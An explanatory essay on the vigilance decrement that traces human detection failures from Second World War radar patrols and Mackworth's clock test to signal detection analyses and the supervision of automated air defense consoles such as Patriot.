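# The vigilance decrement, from wartime radar watches to automated air defense consoles

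## The watchkeeper's task and how detection is measured

The vigilance decrement is the fall in a person's detection of rare signals, or the slowing of their responses, as time on watch increases. A watch is a continuous period of monitoring a display or other source for signals. Anything the observer has to judge during a watch is an event, and a signal is the rare event that calls for a response. Research on the decrement began in the Second World War. The National Academies chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that British radar observers on patrol for submarines missed more of them the longer they were on watch, despite long training and every reason to do well. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* recounts that the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, and that he reproduced the decline in the laboratory with a pointer that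 occasionally skipped a step.

*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review from Dalhousie University, lists road safety, radiology, air traffic control and civil defense as other fields where failures of this kind matter. Automated air defense is harder to place on this list because a computer now does most of the searching and the crew spends much of its time watching the computer.

### Two people at a screen

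On the evening of 1 March 1943, two Wellington bombers left Chivenor, in Devon, to search the Bay of Biscay with a new air-to-surface-vessel radar, the ASV Mark III. German submarines crossed the bay between their French ports and the Atlantic. Their crews had learned to listen for the older radar's transmissions and dive in time, so the new set used a much shorter wavelength. Lovell (1945), a physicist whose laboratory group adapted the set for these aircraft, described the first patrols. The operator searched his scope for the echo of a surfaced submarine, the aircraft homed on it, and the crew lit it with a searchlight over about the last mile. On the night of 17 March, an aircraft picked up a submarine at nine miles, but the searchlight jammed. The next night, the same aircraft found another at seven miles and attacked it with six depth charges. Lovell later recalled, in an account for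 Web of Stories, that a senior member of his staff had gone into uniform to fly as operator on one of these early patrols.

The scope made submarines hard to pick out. The reference article *ASV Mark III radar* describes a submarine's echo as an arc at least ten degrees wide, not a distinct dot. Other large objects at the same range produced similar arcs that could overlap the submarine's, and large waves in a medium or high sea could hide the echo. Signals were also scarce. Lovell counted 13 sightings in March 1943 and 24 in April. Chivenor had twelve of the new sets by the end of February, so the March sightings averaged about one per set.

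The other watchkeeper operates the U.S. Army's Patriot missile system, which entered service in the early 1980s, from a console in an air-conditioned shelter on the back of a truck. A radar outside detects and tracks objects in the sky and sends the tracks to the computer in the shelter. According to the Army manual chapter *Patriot Air Defense System*, the system then identifies each target as unknown, friendly or hostile. The software also works out which targets are threatening and in what order to engage them, and shows the operators the result. The Army's 1997 field manual *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* explains that in semi-automatic mode the system waits for the operator to order the engagement, while in automatic mode it goes ahead unless the operator stops it. These manuals are more than twenty years old and the software will have changed since, but the distinction between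 the two modes is what matters for a watchkeeper.

Engineers call this kind of work supervisory control. A person sets goals for an automated process, monitors it, and intervenes when needed. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a report for the Army Research Laboratory, traces the idea to the engineer Thomas Sheridan and a problem in space flight. A controller on Earth cannot steer a distant craft moment by moment when each message takes minutes or hours to arrive, so some of the control has to be on board. Air defense now uses a similar arrangement because threats approach too fast for people to work through every step themselves.

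Sheridan also drew up a ten-step scale of automation, running from a computer that offers no help to one that ignores the operator. Semi-automatic mode fits the step at which the computer acts only if the operator approves. Automatic mode fits the next step up, where the operator has a limited time to veto. An inattentive operator therefore lets an attacker through in semi-automatic mode but lets a mistaken engagement go ahead in automatic mode. Operators can change modes during a battle, so one person may face both risks in a single watch. Hawley and colleagues describe the switch to automatic as trading control to the computer.

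### What the operator has to notice

In laboratory studies, the observer usually watches for one kind of signal. A person supervising a system like Patriot has at least three detection jobs, each with a different kind of signal.

A threat that the system has missed is most like the wartime problem, because the operator has to notice a danger that nobody has pointed out. But the operator over the Bay of Biscay watched the radar echoes themselves, whereas a supervisor sees them only after a computer has processed them. If the system never formed a track, the display shows nothing to find, and the operator can learn of the threat only from another source, such as early-warning data or a call from another unit. Watching the display more closely helps only when the system shows the track but has classified it as harmless.

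When the system mislabels a friendly or civilian aircraft as hostile, the track itself may be easy to see. The signal is a mismatch between the label and other information available to the operator, such as the aircraft's height, speed, or route, or what another unit knows about it. Patriot battalions generally keep a voice circuit with brigade headquarters for identification, separate from the one for engagements, so they can ask about a track, but someone has to doubt its label first. Semi-automatic mode offers little protection when the operator approves engagements based on the label alone. Hawley and colleagues attribute Patriot's fratricides, its mistaken attacks on friendly forces, to misclassified tracks.

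The operator also has to notice when the system itself fails. Patriot's software checks its own equipment and reports many faults, but the crew has to catch the ones it misses. Some of these may be inherently hard to see. Hawley and colleagues cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out that an automatic controller can compensate for a developing fault and keep the indicators steady until it is too late to act. To catch such a fault, the operator needs the expertise to know how the system should behave, as well as attention. Automation tends to add to this monitoring load, because a more complex system has more status indications to watch, even though it leaves the operator less to do.

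An operator looking for a missed threat is searching the outside world, while one checking labels or equipment is inspecting a machine, and the operator's opinion of the machine affects how carefully they inspect it. Someone who has seen it get a thousand tracks right has a reason to check the next one less carefully, regardless of how long the watch has lasted. Results from experiments with faint echoes and skipping pointers therefore apply most directly to finding missed threats. They may also apply to the other two tasks, but that requires separate evidence.

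### Decline, poor performance, fatigue and overload

A decrement is a fall in the detection rate during a watch, whereas the overall level of detection is the share of signals detected across the whole watch. Suppose one crew detects 90 percent of signals in its first half-hour and 75 percent in its last, while a second crew detects 50 percent throughout. Only the first crew shows a decrement, but a commander would still prefer it because it detects more signals than the second even in its last half-hour.

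*Vigilance and Target Detection* describes experiments by Adams and his associates in which observers monitored between 6 and 36 sources, any of which could present a signal at any moment. The decrement was small or absent, even in sessions that lasted for hours, yet the observers still missed many signals. In the 1970s, a report for the FAA, the American aviation regulator, cautioned that the familiar picture of a steep early drop that levels off within half an hour rested almost entirely on simple tasks, and that people often assumed it held for complex ones. For an air defense crew, then, a steady detection rate over a four-hour watch would be weak reassurance without knowing how high the rate was.

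Sleep loss can make a person perform badly from the first minute of a watch, whereas a vigilance decrement can appear even in someone who is rested. *The vigilance decrement* describes the standard test for sleep loss, the psychomotor vigilance task, in which a person presses a key as soon as a timer starts. The test usually lasts ten minutes or less, and researchers conventionally count any response of half a second or longer as a lapse. Partial and total sleep loss both produce moderate to large effects on the test, even in three-minute versions. Sleep loss can also make the decline during a watch steeper, so researchers who want to separate the two effects have to compare rested and tired observers at the same points in the watch.

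Operators are overloaded when they have more tracks and messages than they can handle in the time available. Vigilance research mostly concerns underload, long stretches in which little happens. Hawley and colleagues warn that designers look for overload first, although underload can be the more troublesome of the two. *The Watching* (Gawron, 2019), a review of the field, cites experiments in which people found monitoring mentally demanding and frustrating, so the word "underload" can mislead if it suggests an easy job. The same crew may face both conditions in one night if a raid follows hours of inactivity.

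### Hits, false alarms and two numbers

An observer who reports a signal that is present scores a hit, and failing to report it is a miss. Reporting a signal when none is present is a false alarm, and staying silent in that case is a correct rejection. The hit rate, H, is the share of signals that the observer reports. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of non-signal events that the observer reports as signals.

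The hit rate depends both on how well the observer can see the signals and on how willing they are to say "yes", which varies with their expectations and the consequences of a mistake. Signal detection theory separates these two influences. It assumes that every event produces some amount of evidence in the observer's mind. These amounts follow a bell curve for non-signals and a second bell curve, with a higher average, for signals. Because the curves overlap, some signals and non-signals feel the same, so the observer has to pick a cut-off and report anything above it.

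Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two curves. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off. Both follow from the two rates:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve with that proportion of the area below it, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. When c is zero, the cut-off is halfway between the curves. A higher c means that the observer demands more evidence before reporting a signal, and so makes fewer correct detections and fewer false alarms.

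Take an observer who starts a watch with a hit rate of 80 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. Since z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.05) is −1.64, d′ is 0.84 + 1.64, or about 2.5, and c is −(0.84 − 1.64)/2, or 0.4. Later in the watch the hit rate has dropped to 60 percent. Here are three invented explanations for that drop, with the false-alarm rate that each would produce:

| Point in the watch | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
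|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% | 5% | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Later, if the observer demands more evidence | 60% | 1.3% | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Later, if the observer discriminates less well | 60% | 14.5% | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Later, if the observer attends to three events in four | 60% | 3.75% | 2.0 | 0.8 |

Someone who knew only the hit rates could not tell these cases apart, and they call for different responses. Warning the crew about the consequences of a miss might persuade a cautious observer to report more, but it would not make a faint echo clearer.

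The bottom row shows how lapses can distort both measures. For a quarter of the watch, made up of scattered moments, this observer is not attending to the display and cannot report any event. For the rest of the watch, sensitivity and criterion are the same as at the start, but the formulas still give a lower d′ and a higher c. *The vigilance decrement* states more generally that a stretch without responses is hard to distinguish from a stricter criterion combined with a loss of sensitivity.

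Many studies report β instead of c. β is a likelihood ratio, calculated by dividing how often signals produce evidence of exactly the strength at the cut-off by how often non-signals do. *The vigilance decrement* mistakenly describes it as the ratio of hits to false alarms. In the top row of the table, β is about 2.7, but the ratio of hits to false alarms is 80 to 5, or 16. With bell curves of equal width, β equals e raised to the power d′ × c, so it can change when only sensitivity has changed. In the row where the observer discriminates less well, c stays at 0.4 and β falls to 1.7. The best cut-off depends on how rare signals are and how serious each kind of error is.

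This analysis assumes that the curves are always normal and equally wide, and that an observer can line up all the evidence along one dimension. Gawron reports that the British psychologist Donald Broadbent doubted both assumptions. The second works well enough for a slightly brighter flash, but less well for an airliner labeled hostile, because height, speed, route and a radio report are different kinds of evidence and may conflict.

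Rare signals cause a more basic difficulty. If a watch contains two signals, the hit rate can only be 0, 50 or 100 percent, and z is infinite at both extremes. Researchers get around this by pooling many watches or adding a small correction to the counts, but neither helps much with a crew that meets one real threat a year. The false-alarm rate is no easier to obtain in the field, because non-signals in a sky or a sea cannot be counted. Lovell had the sightings and an estimate of how many submarines were using the bay, but no count of those that had appeared on a scope and gone unreported. Calculating d′ and c requires knowing where every signal was, which in practice usually means inserting the signals deliberately.

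## Wartime radar trials and Mackworth's clock test

Coastal Command, the branch of the Royal Air Force that hunted submarines, was unhappy with its airborne radar. Its aircraft had carried air-to-surface-vessel sets since about the middle of 1941, but the crews were finding few submarines with them. *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963), an official Air Ministry history, describes how the command's own scientists investigated the complaint. They examined the equipment first, and early in 1942 they compared the average range at which different squadrons detected similar targets. No. 502 Squadron, which flew Whitley bombers with the Mark II set, did considerably worse than the rest. It was also the only squadron properly trained for night work over the Bay of Biscay. Within six weeks the command had withdrawn it for re-equipment.

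Crews were also searching from too high up, following an air staff policy based on trials and theory which suggested that a radar's range grew with the square root of the aircraft's height. On operations, the scientists found that range grew much more slowly above 500 to 1,000 feet, while unwanted echoes from the sea kept growing at about the square-root rate. With the Mark II set, crews gained little or nothing by searching from above 2,000 feet, and in rough seas the best height was lower still. The scientists sometimes found it extremely difficult to tell whether a change in range came from maintenance, the operators or a different mix of targets.

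A shortage of contacts was therefore poor evidence of inattention. But the operators also contributed to it by spotting some echoes late and missing others. The scientists noticed that aircraft with large crews picked up more targets than aircraft with small ones. A large crew can relieve its radar operator more often, which would fit a decline in performance with time on watch. But large crews also tend to fly in larger aircraft, perhaps with different radar installations, so the comparison is weak evidence of such a decline.

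### Counting contacts by time on watch

In 1943 the Cambridge psychologists Kenneth Craik and Norman Mackworth sent Coastal Command an unpublished report called *Preliminary notes on the optimum length of ASV Mark III watch*. By then the question had narrowed from whether the radar worked to how long one person should watch it. American researchers were asking the same thing. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) dates the start of a large aviation psychology program for the U.S. Army to 1940. In 1944 I. H. Anderson reported on radar operator fatigue to the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the American wartime research agency, covering both the length of operating periods and their repetition. Repetition is a separate problem because an operator who flies night after night might manage an hour well on the first night and badly on the tenth.

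Early in 1944, Coastal Command's scientists used operational records to study the question. They sorted contacts by how long the operator had been on watch, separating submarines from other aircraft. Raw counts would have been misleading because fewer watches last 70 minutes than 20, so they compared the contacts at each point with the number of watches that had run that long. Suppose 200 watches reach 20 minutes and 100 of those reach 70. If operators perform equally well throughout, there should be half as many contacts around 70 minutes as around 20. If there are only a quarter as many, operators are finding targets at half the earlier rate.

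According to the Air Ministry, radar operators' efficiency rose to a peak after about a quarter of an hour, then fell rapidly, and remained low after about 40 minutes. The Medical Research Council's applied psychology unit at Cambridge investigated independently, and both groups concluded that a watch should never last more than half an hour. The average watch had lasted well over an hour until Coastal Command accepted the evidence and introduced a drill for changing operators every 45 minutes.

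The scientists had measured a fall in contacts rather than a rise in misses, since nobody knew how many submarines the operators had failed to see at each stage of a watch. The method also assumes that targets were as likely to come within range late in a watch as early in it. That assumption could fail if crews ended the watch to attack whenever the operator found a submarine, because the watches that ran to 70 minutes would then tend to be the ones over empty sea. Small crews could also distort the result. They had fewer people to take over, so they probably supplied more of the long watches, and they found fewer targets anyway.

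But both distortions should grow as the shorter watches drop out, and the steep fall came between 15 and 40 minutes. The average watch lasted well over an hour, so most were probably still running then, which makes a real decline the likelier explanation. The size of the decline is uncertain because the official history doesn't give the number of watches or contacts.

The wartime operators' improvement in the first quarter of an hour is odd, because *Vigilance and Target Detection*, reviewing later laboratory work, reports that at least half of the eventual loss comes within the first 15 minutes. The operators may have needed time to settle in. *Factors Affecting Radar Operator Efficiency*, a paper from 1960, names the brightness of the scope as one of the most important influences on whether an operator sees a target. Someone who has just sat down in a dark aircraft may not have set the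 brightness well or adapted to the screen. If that is the reason, very short watches would have a drawback, because the crew would spend more of the night adjusting.

### False contacts

Some of what the operators reported wasn't a submarine at all. The problem became pressing in the autumn of 1943, when German submarines began to carry a receiver that could detect the new radar. Contacts were disappearing before anyone saw what had caused them. A submarine might have heard the radar and dived, or the echo might have come from another aircraft or from fish. The scientists reasoned that echoes from natural causes would increase with the amount of flying, whereas echoes from submarines would increase with the amount of flying multiplied by the density of submarines on the surface. They arrived at this formula:

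K = aE/1,000 + b

K is the number of contacts per 1,000 hours of flying, and E is the number of surfaced submarines per million square miles. The quantity a is the area in square miles that a crew effectively searches in an hour, and b is the number of contacts per 1,000 hours that come from something other than a submarine. For example, if a were 2,000 and E were 10, crews would make 20 real contacts in 1,000 hours, in addition to the b false ones. The scientists plotted K against E for each type of radar, separately for day and night, so that they could read a from the slope of the line and b from the point where it met the vertical axis.

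Expressing false alarms per hour of flying gets around part of the difficulty of counting them in the field. The scientists could also estimate the overall level of detection by comparing the area a crew effectively searched with the area the radar should have swept. But these were averages over months of flying, and the Air Ministry reports no such estimates for different points in a watch, so the fall in contacts could come from either lower sensitivity or a stricter criterion.

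It is just as hard to say whether the 45-minute drill helped. Early in 1944 German submarines began to use the Schnorkel, a tube that let them recharge their batteries while submerged. On average, radar picked up a Schnorkel at about a third of the range of a surfaced submarine, and crews missed many Schnorkels altogether. From a week after the Normandy landings, almost all of Coastal Command's submarine targets were Schnorkels. A change that large would have made any improvement from fresher operators very hard to see.

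### The pointer and its double jumps

Mackworth's laboratory task left out the aircraft, the sea and the changing enemy. He had described it in unpublished notes by 1944 and published a first account in 1948, in *The breakdown of vigilance during prolonged visual search*. The 156-page *Researches on the measurement of human performance* (Mackworth, 1950) set out the wider program.

Shalev describes a six-inch pointer, like the hand of a clock, that moved around a plain white surface by the same distance every second. Occasionally it jumped twice that distance, and the observer had to report it. Shalev counts 12 of these signals in 20 minutes, while io9's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock*, a popular article, gives about 12 per half-hour. Both can be right if each half-hour had its 12 signals in the first 20 minutes and none in the last ten. On that reading, an observer who sat through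 the full two hours saw 48 signals among 7,200 movements, or about one in 150.

Detection fell after the first half-hour and stayed low for the rest of the session. Observers also took longer to respond. Shalev calls the fall drastic, whereas *Vigilance and Target Detection* puts it at about 10 percent after 30 minutes, followed by a more gradual decline. Other secondary accounts give 10 to 15 percent. With twelve signals in a half-hour, a drop of 10 percentage points is a little more than one extra miss per observer. An average over many people can establish a drop of that size, but a supervisor watching one person for one half-hour could not tell it from chance.

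Other laboratories found larger declines. *The vigilance decrement* reproduces three curves from different laboratories, all for tasks with about 30 signals an hour in which observers knew where a signal would appear. In one, observers started near 85 percent and finished at about 75 percent, which was still higher than the other two groups' starting levels. Those groups started at about 67 and 72 percent and finished slightly above 50.

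The clock test could not show exactly when performance began to decline, although it is usually cited as evidence that people can watch well for half an hour and no longer. Its results were averaged over half-hour periods, so a decline would appear at the 30-minute boundary whether it began at minute 10 or minute 29. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that the decline in later experiments was complete 20 to 35 minutes after the start, and that in especially demanding tasks it appeared within the first few minutes. A half-hour limit would therefore keep observers from working through the worst period, but much of the decline could already have happened by the time they were relieved.

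### Breaks, a telephone call and a false warning

Mackworth had one group watch for half an hour, rest for half an hour and then watch for another half-hour. Shalev reports that the break fully restored performance. This variation bears most directly on Coastal Command's rota because it shows that the loss was temporary and that a break could reverse it. It does not show whether ten minutes of rest would have been enough, or whether the recovery would last through a whole night of alternating watches. Later trials of rest breaks had to address those questions.

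In another variation, observers watched the clock for two hours while waiting for instructions by telephone. The only message came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. Waiting for the call made performance worse overall, but detection rose sharply after the message arrived.

A third group also watched a second display, with a marker for an aircraft. After an hour the aircraft supposedly entered a danger zone. The experimenters had warned observers to be especially alert then and to expect more signals, but detection did not improve.

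These two results are harder to reconcile than summaries suggest. *The vigilance decrement* classes the telephone call as an interruption that reduced the decline, and says separately that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. But the telephone message was itself an appeal to try harder. It also broke the monotony, came from another person, and ended an hour of waiting for the phone to ring, which had been making performance worse. Any of these could explain the improvement. The danger-zone warning came in advance and through a display, so it encouraged effort but lacked most of the call's other features.

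Shalev concludes from the failed warning that making people more aware of a task's aims does not relieve the decrement. One false warning is not enough to support that conclusion. Observers who were told to expect more signals, and then saw no more than before, had some reason to stop believing the warning. A warning that had proved true in the past might work better, and an air defense crew told that a raid is coming is closer to that situation.

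Knowledge of results, feedback that tells observers whether each response was right, also reduced or removed the decline. Amphetamine did too, at least in the short term. Feedback is easy to give in a laboratory, where the experimenter knows when every double jump will come, but it was mostly impossible over the Bay of Biscay, where an operator who missed a submarine would usually never learn that it had been there. Amphetamine did not make the pointer easier to see, so its effect shows that the decline depended on the observer's condition as well as on the display. Mackworth explained the decline as a form of inhibition, an idea he took from research on conditioned reflexes.

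Mackworth also used a listening task and a simulated radar display. The decline also appeared with sounds, which people can hear without facing the source. This rules out the simplest explanation, that observers' eyes grew tired or wandered from the dial. The radar simulation was separate from the clock test, although *Vigilance and Target Detection* calls the clock itself a simulated radar display.

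### Eight-hour shifts and other versions of the story

The history of the clock test has become simpler with retelling. In one version, radar operators worked eight-hour shifts, Mackworth showed that they began missing targets after half an hour, and the air force shortened the shifts. But Coastal Command watches averaged well over an hour. The two figures may describe different things, since an operator could be on duty for eight hours and sit at the scope for only part of that time. Comparing an eight-hour duty period with a half-hour limit on time at the scope makes the reform look about ten times as large as it was.

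It is well documented that Coastal Command shortened its watches on scientific advice, but it settled on 45 minutes, where both groups of scientists had recommended 30 at most. By the scientists' own figures, an operator's efficiency would have been low for roughly the last five minutes of each new watch. The Air Ministry credits the change to evidence from both groups (its own analysis of contacts and the Cambridge investigation) and does not mention the clock. Mackworth had written up the clock test by 1944, so it may have been part of what the Cambridge unit offered, but saying that it changed the watches gives it credit that belongs at least partly to the people who had gone through the patrol records.

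Craik and Mackworth's note dates from 1943, and Coastal Command analysed contacts by time on watch early in 1944. Before that analysis, the command had only a complaint about missed echoes and a suspicion about long watches. Popular accounts tend to say that the air force discovered the decline on patrol and Mackworth then confirmed it in the laboratory. In fact, the two groups worked separately and produced their evidence at about the same time, so their agreement supports the decrement better than the popular story does.

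In Mackworth's sessions, performance declined after the first 30 minutes. One textbook wrongly says that he found decrements very slow to appear and that people could monitor dull tasks for many hours before making significant lapses. His sessions lasted two hours at most, too short to show what happens over many hours.

### What the pointer leaves out

The clock reproduces some of what made the radar operator's job hard. The signals are scarce and irregular, little happens between them, and the observer cannot make one appear. Mackworth knew when every signal occurred, so he could count misses, which the air force could not do.

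The clock gave an observer about twelve signals in half an hour. At the March 1943 rate of about one sighting per radar set, a single set at Chivenor would have needed nearly a year to produce as many. Its operators were not idle between sightings, because they also had friendly aircraft to report, as well as the false contacts that the scientists were trying to estimate. Still, a person who sees a double jump every few minutes has regular proof that signals exist and are worth watching for. The clock test therefore can't show how people perform when signals are extremely rare.

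A double jump is also over in a moment, so an observer who glances away misses it for good. A submarine's echo could appear on the scope repeatedly. An aircraft flying at 150 miles an hour needs more than three minutes to cover the nine miles at which the first echo appeared, so an operator who missed the echo at first might still find it. Outright misses are therefore probably more likely on the clock than on the scope. Late detection still mattered on patrol, because a submarine that had been underwater for even a few seconds was much harder to kill than one still in view. The closest equivalent in the clock test is the slowing of responses, which has had much less attention than the misses.

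The scope was harder to watch in other ways, because an echo could appear anywhere on the screen and had to be picked out from the clutter, whereas the observer at the clock always knew where to look. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that such uncertainty lowers performance and draws observers toward the parts of a display where they expect signals, so an operator can miss a target by searching badly as well as by not attending. These difficulties may help explain why, against surfaced submarines, crews on operations achieved only about 40 percent of the range that the same equipment reached in trials. The Air Ministry attributes the gap to the harder task that operations set for both the operators and the equipment. A gap that large would concern a commander even if operators' performance never declined during a watch.

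The pace of the clock may have made the decline steeper. It presented 60 movements a minute, and the observer had to judge every one. In later experiments, people detected fewer signals and declined more sharply when events came faster. *Vigilance and Target Detection* gives 5 a minute as an example of a slow rate and 30 as an example of a fast one. A radar scope has no event rate in this sense, because the sweep refreshes the whole picture and the operator chooses how many patches to inspect and how closely. Critics of laboratory vigilance tasks have emphasized such differences. For radar operators, the contact records are more direct evidence of a decline, despite their faults. The clock test's main contribution was to show that a decline could occur when the equipment, the weather and the enemy all stayed the same.

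## Laboratory experiments on what changes in the observer during a watch

Norman Mackworth could count the double jumps his observers missed but could not tell why they missed them. After an hour at the clock, they might have become worse at telling a double jump from a single one, which would lower their sensitivity, d′. They might have become more reluctant to report a jump they were unsure about, which would raise their criterion, c. Or they might have become less inclined to look at the pointer at all, a lapse that signal detection theory has no measure for. Psychologists have disagreed since 1963 about which of these changes explains the vigilance decrement, and the evidence often depends on a handful of false alarms.

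The table shows three ways an observer's hit rate could fall from 85 to 70 percent during a watch. The last column assumes a 15-minute block with 30 signals and 420 other events.

| Point in the watch | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Expected false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 85% | 2% | 3.09 | 0.51 | 8.4 |
| Later, with lower sensitivity | 70% | 2% | 2.58 | 0.76 | 8.4 |
| Later, with a stricter criterion | 70% | 0.5% | 3.10 | 1.03 | 2.1 |
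| Later, with lapses on 17.6% of events | 70% | 1.65% | 2.66 | 0.80 | 6.9 |

The stricter observer makes about two false alarms in the block, the one who lapses about seven, and the less sensitive one about eight. Chance would move a count of eight up or down by about three, so nobody could tell lapses from lower sensitivity in one person's record, and even the stricter criterion would be hard to identify with confidence.

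The criterion, c, also rises in the row for lower sensitivity, although that observer has not become more cautious. The cut-off has not moved relative to the non-signal curve. But c is the distance from the cut-off to the midpoint between the two curves, and that midpoint has moved because the signal curve is now closer to the non-signal curve. A rise in c is therefore weak evidence of greater caution unless d′ has held steady.

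### Two clocks and a flashing light

At a symposium on vigilance in 1961, Donald Broadbent remarked that most researchers paid little attention to false alarms. They assumed that an observer either detects a signal or guesses, so they used false alarms to estimate how often observers guessed and lowered the hit rate accordingly. Broadbent and Margaret Gregory had instead asked observers how confident they were. Someone who can answer "sure" or "not sure" is using a strict cut-off and a lenient one at the same time, so a single watch yields several pairs of hit and false-alarm rates. Researchers can plot these pairs as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve and estimate sensitivity more safely than from one pair.

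The answers fitted a model of overlapping bell curves better than a model of guessing. In *Vigilance considered as a statistical decision* (1963), Broadbent and Gregory concluded that their observers' criterion for reporting a signal had become stricter as the watch went on. *The vigilance decrement*, which follows the dispute from its beginning, points out that detections did not fall in that study, so there was no decrement for the stricter criterion to explain.

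Jane Mackworth and Taylor reached the opposite conclusion in the same year. Their clock hand moved smoothly instead of jumping, and the signal was a brief pause. Sensitivity fell during the watch in both easy versions (d′ about 3) and hard ones (d′ about 1). It also fell in forced-choice tests, where cautious observers could not stay silent, so caution cannot have been the whole explanation. Lapses are harder to rule out, because an observer who was not looking when the hand paused still has to choose and will often choose wrongly. This lowers d′ just as poorer discrimination would.

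Smooth movement creates a further difficulty because it does not divide the watch into events. The observers responded every five seconds, but the pause was much shorter. They may have made many small judgments in each interval, but d′ was calculated as if they had made only one.

Broadbent and Gregory tried again in 1965. A light flashed every 3.5 seconds, and the signal was a slightly brighter flash that came between about one and three and a half times a minute. Observers answered yes or no to every flash and said how confident they were. Again d′ did not fall. Broadbent and Gregory suggested that sensitivity drops only in tasks that require difficult sensory adjustments. *The vigilance decrement* rejects this because Broadbent and Gregory's tasks were in the middle of the range of difficulty that Mackworth and Taylor had covered.

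Jane Mackworth's later experiments came closer to resolving the disagreement. In 1965 she used brighter flashes as signals and found that d′ fell when the ordinary flashes came quickly but not when they came slowly. In 1968 she compared her smooth clock with Norman Mackworth's jumping clock, the task that made the vigilance decrement famous, and d′ fell only on the smooth one. The decrement on the jumping clock may therefore not involve a loss of sensitivity.

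Jerison and Pickett had already offered a third explanation in a 1963 review, which emphasized the observer's decisions about whether to attend to the display. To attend to a visual display, an observer must first point the head and eyes at it and focus, and may stop doing any of these. But the decrement also occurs with sounds and touch, so observers must be able to stop attending without moving. For the next half-century, researchers argued mainly about d′ and the criterion, and few measured lapses of attention separately.

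By 1970 the psychologists Swets and Kristofferson could list more than ten studies in which d′ had not fallen. Most of the clear falls they found came from smooth-clock experiments by Mackworth, Taylor or both. They advised researchers to use weaker signals, aim for false-alarm rates above 2 percent, and collect ROC curves where possible. In 1977 Swets, who had helped develop signal detection theory, reviewed about 30 more studies, around half of them from industry. He found that observers consistently became stricter about reporting signals, and that this often accounted for the whole decline in detections. He considered a loss of sensitivity "not very likely", and where researchers did find a significant one, it was about 20 percent.

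A 20 percent loss would still matter to a watchkeeper. For the observer in the table, it would lower d′ from 3.09 to about 2.47. If false alarms stayed at 2 percent, the hit rate would fall from 85 to about 66 percent.

### Fast events and remembered standards

Raja Parasuraman thought the conflicting results came from different kinds of task. In a simultaneous task, the event itself contains everything the observer needs to judge it. In a successive task, the observer has to compare the event with a standard held in memory. He and D. R. Davies had sorted the published experiments by this distinction, by event rate, by the sense involved and by the number of sources to watch. They found losses of sensitivity only in successive tasks with a high event rate, in practice at least one event every 2.5 seconds.

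Parasuraman tested the idea in 1979 with sounds. In his simultaneous task, every event was a short burst of noise, and the signal was a tone inside it. In his successive task, every event was a tone and the signal was a slightly louder one, so listeners had to remember how loud the ordinary tone was. Four groups each did one of the tasks at either 15 or 30 events a minute, for three 15-minute blocks. Signals came about once a minute at the slow rate and twice a minute at the fast one, so their share of events was the same. Listeners rated their confidence after every event, and he used the ratings to plot ROC curves.

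Hits and false alarms fell in all four groups, which is what a stricter criterion produces. Sensitivity (d′) fell only in the group that did the successive task at the fast rate. A second experiment used pairs of lights. Sensitivity fell when the signal was a slight dimming of both lights, which observers could recognize only by remembering the usual brightness. It did not fall when one light was dimmer than the other, or when a small circle appeared in the middle of one of them.

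The scheme accounts for most of the earlier disagreement. Broadbent and Gregory's observers had to remember the usual brightness to detect a brighter flash, but the flashes came slowly, once every 3.5 seconds. Baddeley and Colquhoun (1969) showed observers a row of six disks every two seconds and asked whether one was larger than the rest. The rows came quickly, but observers could compare the disks on the screen without relying on memory, and d′ held steady while the criterion rose. Jane Mackworth's flash task both required memory and had a fast event rate. Her smooth clock task is harder to classify because the hand moved continuously, so there was no event rate.

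Nuechterlein, Parasuraman and Jiang (1983) found an exception. They showed people a stream of blurred digits and asked them to respond to zeros. Sensitivity fell within the first five minutes of a ten-minute session, even though each digit contained all the information needed to decide whether to respond. Badly degraded images, like memory load, seem able to reduce sensitivity over time.

In 1995, Judi See and colleagues reported a meta-analysis of 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992. Most of the 138 experimental conditions showed some loss of sensitivity. The mean effect size was 0.73 and the median 0.55; one condition with an effect size near 5 raised the mean. They concluded that losses of sensitivity were much more common than earlier reviewers had believed and were not confined to fast successive tasks.

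See and colleagues calculated these effect sizes by subtracting sensitivity in the last period from sensitivity in the first, then dividing by a measure of how much that change varied from person to person. A small decline therefore gives a large effect size if everyone declines by nearly the same amount. An effect of 0.73 does not mean that d′ fell by 0.73, or by 73 percent of the usual difference between one person and another.

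The type of task still mattered. See and colleagues separated sensory tasks, which depend on physical features such as brightness, from cognitive ones, which depend on symbols such as digits. As the event rate rose from 5 to 60 a minute, the predicted loss climbed from near zero to about 1.0 in successive sensory tasks and to about 0.5 in simultaneous cognitive tasks. It shrank slightly in simultaneous sensory and successive cognitive tasks. No simple account of memory load predicts that pattern, and researchers don't apply the categories consistently. *The vigilance decrement* gives the blurred digits as an example of a cognitive task, but Gyles, Yamani and McCarley list the same experiment among the sensory ones in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*.

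Swets and See reached such different conclusions partly because they reviewed different decades. Researchers in the 1980s had Parasuraman's scheme to work from and may have favored the fast, demanding tasks in which they expected a loss. They also increasingly replaced d′ with A′, an index they thought required fewer assumptions about the shape of the curves, and this choice later became part of the dispute.

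### When there are hardly any false alarms

Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2016) argued that much of the evidence for lost sensitivity was an artifact. When observers become stricter about reporting a signal, hits and false alarms should fall together. In many short modern tasks, however, observers make almost no false alarms even at the start, so only the hit rate can fall noticeably. The calculated d′ then drops even if sensitivity has not changed.

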